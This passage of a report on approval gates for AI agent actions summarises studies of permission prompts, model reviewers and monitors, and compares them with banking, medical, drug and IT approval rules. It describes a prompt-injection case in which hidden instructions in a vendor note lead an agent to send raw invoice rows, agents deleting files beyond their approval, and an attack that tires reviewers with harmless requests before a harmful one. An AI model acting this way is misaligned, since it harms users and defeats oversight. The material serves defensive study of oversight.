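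When ConLeash asks for approval, the user can allow access to the requested file, its folder or a larger part of the project, and ConLeash saves that choice as a reusable rule. Choosing a wider location does not change the limits on sensitivity and effects. The rule can also name the particular folder, since "/project/src/" and "/project/secrets/" could otherwise fall into the same class of location. Storing each approved call instead would be safer but would spare the user few prompts, because agents constantly vary details such as file names.

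Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces (recorded sequences of tool calls) with 3,538 steps in total. A language model generated the traces for 13 real MCP servers, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash decided correctly at 98.2 per cent of the steps. It let 98.3 per cent of the harmless calls through without asking and flagged all 1,440 steps that went beyond an approved boundary, but it stopped only 341 of the 356 violations of absolute bans. Because errors accumulated in longer tasks, it got every step right in only 82.6 per cent of the traces that involved several servers.

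The researchers derived the test's correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The percentages therefore measure how reliably the software applies its rules, not whether those rules set the boundaries users would want.

The second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, with 1,435 tool calls. The researchers identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved earlier, and ConLeash detected 278 of them. An "Always Allow" setting for each tool detected none, because it never examines the arguments. In one session, the agent had permission to work in one project and later deleted a folder in another. A key based on the tool's name could not distinguish the deletion from the approved work. Here too, the researchers counted crossings using ConLeash's definition of a boundary, which favours their system over products with a different purpose.

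They also observed 16 people in sessions of about an hour. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13.3 per cent when the only lasting option covered a whole tool. Their saved boundaries let 41.9 per cent of the calls through without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. People evidently give more lasting approvals when they can limit them. Whether that makes them safer depends on how well they choose the limits, and the study offers less evidence about this than about their preferences.

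ConLeash applies fixed rules to a language model's description of each call. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, assigns the four values in 4.69 seconds, and a separate program compares them in 8.2 milliseconds. The model sometimes described two uses of the same tool differently, so the second fell outside the boundary of the first and the user got an unnecessary prompt. An error in the other direction could let through a call that needed approval. Li and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the calls as the model describes them, so the approval record would have to include that description.

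ConLeash would solve only part of the problem with the Northgate payments. It is good at detecting when an agent goes beyond what it did before, but the main danger with repeated payments is that the agent makes the same payment too many times. A duplicate has the same source, destination, sensitivity and effect as the original payment, so it falls within the same boundary, as does each of the forty payments. If the call contains only the supplier's name, a payment to a changed account number also stays within the boundary. ConLeash's rules cannot express time limits. Only two of the 984 traces concerned finance, and neither included a step beyond an approved boundary.

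### How a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence

A reviewer can detect some harms only by connecting a request with earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example close to the bank's work in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

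The user has permitted the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request might be identical to last month's, when "report.csv" contained only totals. This time it breaks the user's instruction because of how the agent made the file, and the request doesn't include that information.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this history. When the agent creates a file, the monitor assigns the file the origins of everything the agent used to make it, whether or not the agent copied any particular piece of data. Before an important action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original instruction. It then reports that the action is allowed, that it violates the instruction, or that the evidence is incomplete.

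The monitor detected 69 of 80 scripted cases in which the violation depended on earlier steps. It detected 48 when the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, and 16 when they removed the accumulated record of earlier steps. Used as a gate, the monitor reduced successful attacks against one agent from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 in another 120. Both agents in these tests used small language models, and the monitor had a complete and trustworthy record of their actions, which a real organisation may not have.

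The researchers also asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact call, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. Those who also saw a statement of the combined effect, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, approved 24.2 per cent. This second drop was smaller than the first and is uncertain. After statistical adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

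Under a standing approval, nobody reviews the individual requests, so only the gate can take the history into account. Suppose the bank lets its agent update suppliers' contact and account details, and separately lets it pay Northgate 480 euros a week. A fraudulent email leads the agent to enter a new account number, and the next payment goes there. Both actions are permitted, and the payment request looks the same as every earlier one. The gate could detect the connection between the email and the payment if it recorded that the account number came from an email and that nobody had confirmed it.

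Such records will sometimes have gaps. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor only part of the history and blocked every action it could not assess, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell to 76.7 per cent. They suggest instead sending such cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. Similarly, if the bank does not know where an account number came from, it could hold that week's payment and ask Brandt to confirm the account with Northgate.

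## How well people, standing rules and model reviewers catch bad actions

Asking Brandt to review a doubtful payment protects the bank only if she notices what is wrong with it. With a standing approval, the protection depends on whether the person who wrote the rule foresaw the cases it would cover. A third option is a model reviewer, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Researchers tested all three in 2026, but mostly with coding agents and recruited volunteers, and very little of the evidence comes from people who approve payments for a living.

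### People who set rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs in an experiment with 113 people who lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

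In the first group, 34 people decided whether to allow each action. In the second, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the 44 participants. The 35 people in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, were in none of these categories and ran automatically.

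| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time on decisions and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 seconds |
| Model reviewer, with referral to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action individually (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but it is unclear whether they saved time, because people needed time to set them.

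The rules protected people so poorly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreach actions, and the "ask" rules sent 199 of them back to the participants as prompts. The participants approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

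People who had set rules were also more lenient when prompted. They approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3 per cent for people who decided every action. Some of this gap comes from selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about private messages, so the prompts went to people who were more open to the idea. But selection cannot explain all of it, since the blocking rates in the table include automatic refusals and the rules group still did worst. Yan's experiment cannot show why. The participants did not notice a problem, since people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

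Yan initially assigned participants to groups at random, but later added more to the rules group alone. The result was similar among the randomly assigned participants, with a gap of 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had set rules. No real money or messages were at stake.

The experiment shows that "ask" is not a safe middle setting, because it protects the user only as well as the answer that follows. It is not evidence that automatic approval fails, since only 15 of the 148 actions ran without a new human decision. Every overreach action that fell under an "allow" rule ran, as expected when nothing else checks it, but few people chose such rules. The rules were also far broader than a standing approval for Northgate would be. A single rule had to cover all spending, wanted or unwanted, and people set it before they had seen any requests. None of the actions was an exact repeat of an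 earlier one.

The clearest case is private information, where every action was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of these actions without stopping any needed work, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know this in advance, and in other categories "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

The second group did not test a model reviewer working alone either, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1 per cent of them. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the required actions, including the ride to the airport.

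### People who answer many requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate cannot by itself prove that users click without reading, though many people cite it as proof, because the rate also depends on how many requests deserved refusal. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.5 per cent.

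*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI uses to decide whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area of the computer in which it normally works. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own staff, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The model approved 713 of the remaining 720, about 99 per cent, because nearly all of them were harmless. But it refused 90.3 per cent of artificial overreach cases.

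Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of single actions but 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are evidently willing to refuse. The difference suggests that they check single actions less carefully, but it doesn't measure how much less, because a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command does.

Anthropic directly measured how closely people check permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that testers refused.

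Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this fall, but part of it may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. Most testers were apparently never reading closely.

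Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and the setting probably made people careless. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and the prompts interrupted the work they thought they had come to do. People did much better when approving was the whole task. Yan's participants blocked 59.6 per cent of overreach when they decided every action, and the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with only a short description. Brandt's job is more like these two studies, since approving payments is part of her work, but none of the three results necessarily applies to her.

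Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the model reviewer. This evidence is weaker than the results from planted commands, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each mode for different work, and because another model graded the harm.

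Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

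About three quarters of the respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Interviewees also mentioned deadlines as a reason to approve without reading. People probably overstate how careful they are in these self-reports. When asked about attention in general, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, a much larger share than said they read requests carefully.

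Salerno and colleagues conclude that a run of approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, so software should not treat it as proof that the user wants the next request approved automatically. Suppose the bank's software offered Brandt a standing approval because she had approved ten Northgate payments in a row. If she had read only the first request and clicked through the other nine because she was tired, the software would be basing a permanent rule on her fatigue.

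According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many saved rules allow the agent to run any Python program, for instance, and such a program can do almost anything. Anthropic's model reviewer ignores rules this broad because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. In 40 per cent of the harm reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the harm was permanent.

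The researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt did not contain enough information for the user to judge the action. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. In one of the 290 reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that task, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

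People publish disasters and not uneventful sessions, so these reports cannot show how often agents damage files, or whether users who approve everything have more damage than users who read each prompt. They do show that inattentive users are only part of the problem. The researchers found a fault in the model's behaviour in 168 reports and in the surrounding software's safeguards in 218.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

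If attention runs out, asking for more approvals could make an organisation less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out when this would happen. The study is a simulation, and no human reviewers took part. Its reviewer catches a dangerous action with a probability *r* that depends on how many requests have come before:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions at first, 60 per cent after 45 requests, and 20 per cent from the 65th onward.

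Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. A gate lets actions below a chosen score run and refers the rest to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the gate scores it too low or if the reviewer is too tired to notice it. Referring more actions makes the first failure less likely but the second more likely.

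| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row of the table, referring every action to the reviewer is worse than referring about two thirds of them. The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the formula Turan assumed for how reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which gives the assumption some support. But they caught about 17 per cent at the start, whereas the simulated reviewer starts by catching everything. Nobody should base settings on the table's percentages until someone has measured how real approvers tire.

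The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one harmful action behind many harmless ones and waits for the reviewer to tire. When the gate referred 88 per cent of routine actions, an attacker who sent 50 harmless actions got the harmful one approved 40 per cent of the time. When it referred 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to exhaust reviewers. At the bank, a fraudster might send dozens of small, genuine-looking invoices before the harmful one.

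Letting Northgate's weekly payment through automatically would therefore save some of Brandt's attention for less familiar requests. The benefit depends on the gate choosing the right payments to let through, and Turan's own gate did this badly. To catch every dangerous action, it had to refer nearly all the safe ones too. However, the actions were unusually hard to judge, and Turan expects the argument to matter less in fields where people can find out the right answer later, such as bank fraud.

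### Model reviewers and consent

Fatigue does not affect model reviewers, and their use is spreading quickly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that, on every plan, new interactive Claude Code sessions now start with a model reviewer unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and tool results because they could contain hostile text from a web page. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

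Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to exceed its instructions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the overreach. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

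In most of these missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and both the agent and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, but as Anthropic put it, "one approval isn't a pattern". Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but none of the versions it tried did more good than harm.

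If a model decides whether an old approval covers a new request, this mistake has the same effect as a match key that is too loose. An auditor can read a match key and see that it is too loose, but a model's judgment about consent may differ from one request to the next. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its model reviewer for high-stakes infrastructure.

Other tests produced very different results, some for the same product. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on maintenance work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files.

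| Test | Product | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands | Claude Code | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial overreach | Codex | 10% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach | Claude Code | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, 253 actions | Claude Code | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues: maintenance requests | Claude Code | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues: maintenance requests | Codex | 93% |
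| Yang and colleagues: maintenance requests | Qwen Code | 80% |

The results vary partly because the products changed between tests. In the test by Ji and colleagues, many actions also never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code allows edits inside a project without review. But the main reason is that users left some limits unstated. In one of Yang's tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The test's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human reviewer with the same information might have approved many of them too.

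Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating the environment, owner and part of the software that the permission covered, and resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers. The reviewers missed 8 to 26 per cent of forbidden actions, down from 67 to 92 per cent. They also wrongly blocked 2 to 3 per cent of permitted actions, down from 10 to 42 per cent. The added sentences contained the rules that defined the right answers, so these results are the best the reviewers could do with perfectly stated limits. When the agents themselves received the sentences, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

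Replacing the reviewing model with a stronger one did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code still missed about as many bad actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software blocks an action when it receives no answer. Extra information about the files' owners and status helped little until the request stated whose files the agent could delete. The information then cut the average miss rate from 9 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent.

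Given the instruction "deal with Northgate's invoices", a model reviewer at the bank likewise could not determine whether Brandt meant to include invoices from other branches or payments to a new account. If the instruction limited the agent to paying open invoices, once each, to the account ending 7730, the reviewer could check each payment against those limits. Ordinary software could also check the account number, without judging what Brandt meant.

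Clear limits are still not enough when the text of a command doesn't show its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which usually removes old build files and builds a program again. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. It may remove only temporary files in one folder, but the source code and its whole history in another. A reviewer that receives only the command can't tell these cases apart.

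Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, without network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1 per cent of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. Systems that judged only the text tended to block both versions or neither. A bank cannot rehearse a payment this way because payments are irreversible, but it could show the reviewer which account the payment would reach and which invoices it would settle.

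### What approval records reveal about attention

Records of who approved a payment also contain evidence of how carefully that person decided. The bank can use them to calculate how often each approver refuses and how long each decision takes. It can also plant test requests to see whether anyone catches them, but all three measures can mislead.

A refusal rate doesn't show how well a reviewer catches bad requests unless the bank knows how many requests were bad. Brandt might approve all 52 Northgate payments in a year because all 52 were correct. To find out, the bank could have a second person re-examine a random sample of approved payments without seeing her decision. Any duplicates in the sample would be errors she missed, but if every payment was sound, her perfect acceptance rate is no cause for concern.

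Comparisons are more useful when the requests are alike. If the bank randomly assigns supplier payments to five approvers and one of them never refuses, that person deserves a closer look. The same applies if Brandt's refusals cluster in the first hour of the day although faulty invoices arrive all day.

A manager who sets a target for refusals will probably get more refusals without more scrutiny. Fuller screens did help volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study catch unsafe requests, but they also lowered the approval rate for legitimate ones from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. The bank therefore needs to count legitimate payments that were refused as well as bad payments that were approved.

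The time between a hold and an approval doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading the request. The gate held the first Northgate payment at 10:12:08, and Brandt approved it at 10:14:31. She may have read it for all of those 143 seconds, or spent most of them on the phone. The record would also need to include when the request appeared on her screen, and even that wouldn't show where she was looking.

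Very short decision times are the most informative. If Brandt approved twenty payments in twenty seconds, she can't have compared each one with its invoice. Longer times are harder to interpret. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description, 38.6 seconds with the full log, and 33.2 seconds with the screen that also stated the combined effect. People with the log were more accurate than those with the short description, but people with the last screen were, if anything, more accurate still, even though they were faster than those with the log.

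Times from different tasks are not comparable either. When Yan's participants decided all 18 actions, they spent about eight seconds on each. This was half the median time for the short description in the other study, yet they refused a larger share of the bad actions. The bank should therefore compare Brandt's times with her own earlier times for the same kind of payment on the same screen. A gradual fall in her times could mean fatigue, or just that she has learned where to find the account number.

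Planted tests come closest to measuring attention because the bank already knows the right answer. It could insert a request to pay an invoice it has already paid, label the request as a test in a part of the record that approvers cannot open, and set the gate to block the payment. Brandt's answer then shows whether she caught this fault. The bank should exclude these tests from her ordinary refusal rate and from any count of real fraud attempts.

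The result depends heavily on the test chosen. An absurd request, such as 480,000 euros for office paper, tests only whether the reviewer is paying any attention. A changed digit in an account number may be impossible to spot if the screen does not show the old number, in which case a miss reveals a fault in the screen rather than in Brandt. Results for model reviewers vary widely for the same reason. The bank would learn most from tests that imitate the errors it fears, such as duplicate invoices and altered bank details, and from giving the same tests to any model reviewer it is considering.

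Catch rates are also imprecise when they rest on few tests. If Brandt caught nine of ten planted requests, her true rate could still lie anywhere between about 55 and almost 100 per cent. Pooling results across a department gives a more precise figure, but it is less informative about any one approver. More frequent tests would also help, but they take up the limited attention that approvers need for real requests, and they may change what they measure. Approvers who expect a test every morning will probably read more carefully, and some will learn to recognise the tests. The extra care may make regular testing worthwhile, but the resulting catch rate applies to approvers who know that tests are coming.

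## How regulated fields already let one approval cover many actions

Like Brandt, bank customers, doctors, drug makers and IT departments face long runs of similar requests, and they did so before AI agents existed. The people who write their rules have had to decide how much of each decision a person may skip. Some of these rules let people prove their identity less often, though they still decide every case. Others let later actions go ahead without a new decision, as a standing approval for Northgate would.

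### Recurring payments and trusted payees in the EU

When a customer in the EU pays online, the bank or other payment provider normally has to apply strong customer authentication. The customer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a fingerprint, which produces a code that works only once. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this step for certain payments.

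Article 14 covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. The customer must authenticate when creating, changing or first initiating the series. The provider may process every later payment without authentication. A weekly payment of 480 euros to Northgate would fit this rule, since only the date changes. Article 14 sets no end date or maximum number of payments, so a series can run until the customer stops it.

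Article 13 lets a customer keep a list of trusted payees. The customer must authenticate to create or change the list, but need not authenticate again to pay someone on it. The amount may vary, so if Northgate were on the list, payments of 480 and 4,800 euros would both qualify. The exemption removes only the identity check. The customer still decides on and initiates each payment, so the rule is less loose than it first seems beside Article 14. If an agent initiated the payments instead, nobody would be deciding on each one.

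For remote payments of up to 30 euros, the provider may skip authentication, whoever the payee is, if the earlier payments since the customer last authenticated either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. A customer can also authenticate once for a whole batch of payments, in which case the authentication code is specific to the named payees and the batch's total.

Providers must keep monitoring for fraud even when they skip authentication. They have to consider at least the amount, known types of fraud, stolen credentials and signs of malware. One exemption lets a provider use this monitoring to score each payment as it happens and skip authentication when the risk is low. An auditor must check the scoring method and the reported fraud rates every year. The provider's overall fraud rate, including exempt payments, must not exceed a set reference rate. Providers must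 also record, at least quarterly, how many payments used each exemption.

None of these articles determines which employee must approve a company's payment. Article 17 allows a further exemption for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that they are equally secure.

The EU's Council adopted new payment legislation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The new regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so it cannot apply before late April 2028. It specifies more precisely when providers must authenticate customers, including for payments that a merchant initiates, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

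### Standing orders in hospitals

An emergency department nurse might give aspirin to a patient with chest pain before a doctor sees the patient. The nurse can do so under a standing order, which sets out in advance what staff may do for patients who meet certain criteria. US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, can use standing orders only under conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020).

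A hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must all approve a standing order. The hospital must be able to show that the order follows nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. The same groups must regularly review whether it is still useful and safe. The regulation gives no expiry date, so an order ends when the hospital withdraws or replaces it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, added these requirements in a 2012 rule that gave hospitals more freedom to use standing orders (Federal Register, 2012).

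The patient changes every time, which is a much bigger change than a new date on a payment, but each use of the order gets its own entry in the patient's medical record. The practitioner who gave the order, or another who is responsible for the patient's care, must promptly date, time and authenticate the entry. If nurses use one order for 200 patients, there should be 200 entries, each with a practitioner accountable for it. The practitioner may sign after the treatment. In an older letter about the rules, CMS required an authenticated order in the record but said the timing of the paperwork should not delay an emergency response.

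The rule is less strict for flu and pneumococcal vaccines. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), staff may give them under a physician-approved hospital policy, without a practitioner's signed order for each patient. Staff must still check each patient for conditions that make the vaccine unsafe.

If the bank copied this scheme, Northgate would get its money on Monday and Brandt would sign for the payment that afternoon. Her signature would make someone responsible for each payment and might reveal a duplicate quickly, but it would come too late to stop one.

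### Several signatures in one sitting

The FDA's Part 11, which requires a signature to show its time and meaning, also has a rule for people who sign many records in a row. Under eCFR's *§ 11.200 Electronic signature components and controls*, a non-biometric signature needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. The first signing in a continuous session requires all of them, but one is enough for later signings in that session, provided that only the signer can use it.

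A reviewer in a drug factory could therefore sign twenty records in one session by entering a code and password for the first and only the password for the other nineteen. The records can be completely different, because the reviewer decides on each one. In a new session, the reviewer must enter both the code and password again. The FDA's main concern was that someone else might use a workstation the signer had left unattended, so it wanted signers to stay nearby and software to log them out after a short period of inactivity.

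The agency also accepts one signature for a group of laboratory tests if the record makes clear that the signer performed them all. The signature applies only to the completed tests and does not authorize anyone to repeat them.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has stricter rules for controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. eCFR's *§ 1311.120 Electronic prescription application requirements* specifies what the prescriber must see, including the patient's name, the drug, its strength and quantity, the directions and any refills. The prescriber marks each prescription as ready and can then sign all those for the same patient with a single two-factor login.

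Staff may prepare a prescription, but only the prescriber named on it can sign it. Changing its required details after the prescriber has marked it ready to sign requires a new review, and changing them after the signature cancels the prescription. eCFR's *§ 1311.140 Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* requires the details to stay on the screen during the login, along with a statement that completing the login legally signs the prescriptions.

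DEA (2010) is one of the few documents in which a regulator gives reasons for limiting bulk approval. The DEA had originally proposed letting one signature cover prescriptions for many patients, with each prescription marked as ready. Practitioners' organisations wanted to go further and approve the whole list by ticking a box marked "all". Two state agencies, an information technology organisation and several software providers objected to signing for many patients at once. Some commenters feared for patients' safety, and others thought a prescriber might miss a fraudulent prescription in a long list. The DEA agreed that the risk was real and limited each signature to one patient.

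The DEA also shortened the process. The draft had required a separate keystroke to agree to a legal statement, and commenters predicted that prescribers would click without reading it. The DEA moved the statement onto the signing screen, where it needs no click. It also stopped requiring the patient's address on that screen, after software providers argued that few prescribers would notice a wrong one. Prescribers still had to mark each prescription and log in once for each patient.

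The software must log every step from a prescription's creation to its transmission, with the time, the person and the outcome, and must prevent anyone from modifying the log. Within seven days of the end of each month, the prescriber receives a list of all controlled-drug prescriptions issued in their name, so they can spot any they never signed. The software must keep its records for two years.

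A prescription can contain a standing approval. For drugs in the less restricted categories, the prescriber states in advance how many refills the pharmacy may supply. For drugs in Schedule II, the most restricted category that doctors can prescribe, a doctor may issue several prescriptions on the same day for up to 90 days' supply in total. Each prescription states the earliest date on which a pharmacy may fill it. These approvals limit the number of repeats, whereas Article 14's recurring payments have no such limit.

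### Pre-approved changes in IT

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of practices for managing IT services, to control changes to systems that other people depend on. ITIL is not law, but an auditor may ask whether an organisation follows the procedures it has adopted. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* explains that ITIL defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly. Routine work would stall if a committee had to review every such change.

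ITIL has a category called the standard change, which the software company BMC describes as a low-risk change that the organisation understands well, has fully documented and has authorised in advance. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university policy, also requires a defined event to trigger the request and tasks that have already worked in practice. Installing an approved program on a new employee's laptop might qualify, because the procedure would be the same each time.

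The people responsible for managing changes first approve the procedure as a whole. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, another version of the policy, requires no new assessment for each standard change and notes that staff often handle these changes as service requests. Each installation handled this way can still have its own ticket. Organisations commonly withdraw a procedure's pre-approved status if it causes an outage or someone alters its steps. A change that does not fit the approved procedure goes through the normal process, with an assessment proportionate to its risk.

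### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody had checked

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, the lender usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge of the records, how much the borrower owes.

Jeffrey Stephan led a team that handled such documents at GMAC Mortgage. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, he testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of their contents. The notary who was supposed to witness his oath was also not present when he signed. This practice became known as robo-signing. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon suspended foreclosures.

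In one of these cases, a Maine court found that the lender's side had submitted Stephan's affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay the borrower's legal costs. The state's highest court strongly criticised the practice in 2011 but upheld the decision not to hold the lender's side in contempt.

Federal banking regulators examined 14 mortgage companies and about 2,800 borrowers' files. In April 2011 they reported that employees had signed affidavits swearing to facts they did not personally know, and that the companies had too few trained staff. They also found that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their loans, but that a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower was in bankruptcy. Most of the affidavits may therefore have supported the right result, but the courts could not tell from the signatures which ones did.

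In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to personally review the records. The Federal Reserve ended its remaining enforcement orders over foreclosures in January 2018.

### Cigna's batch denials

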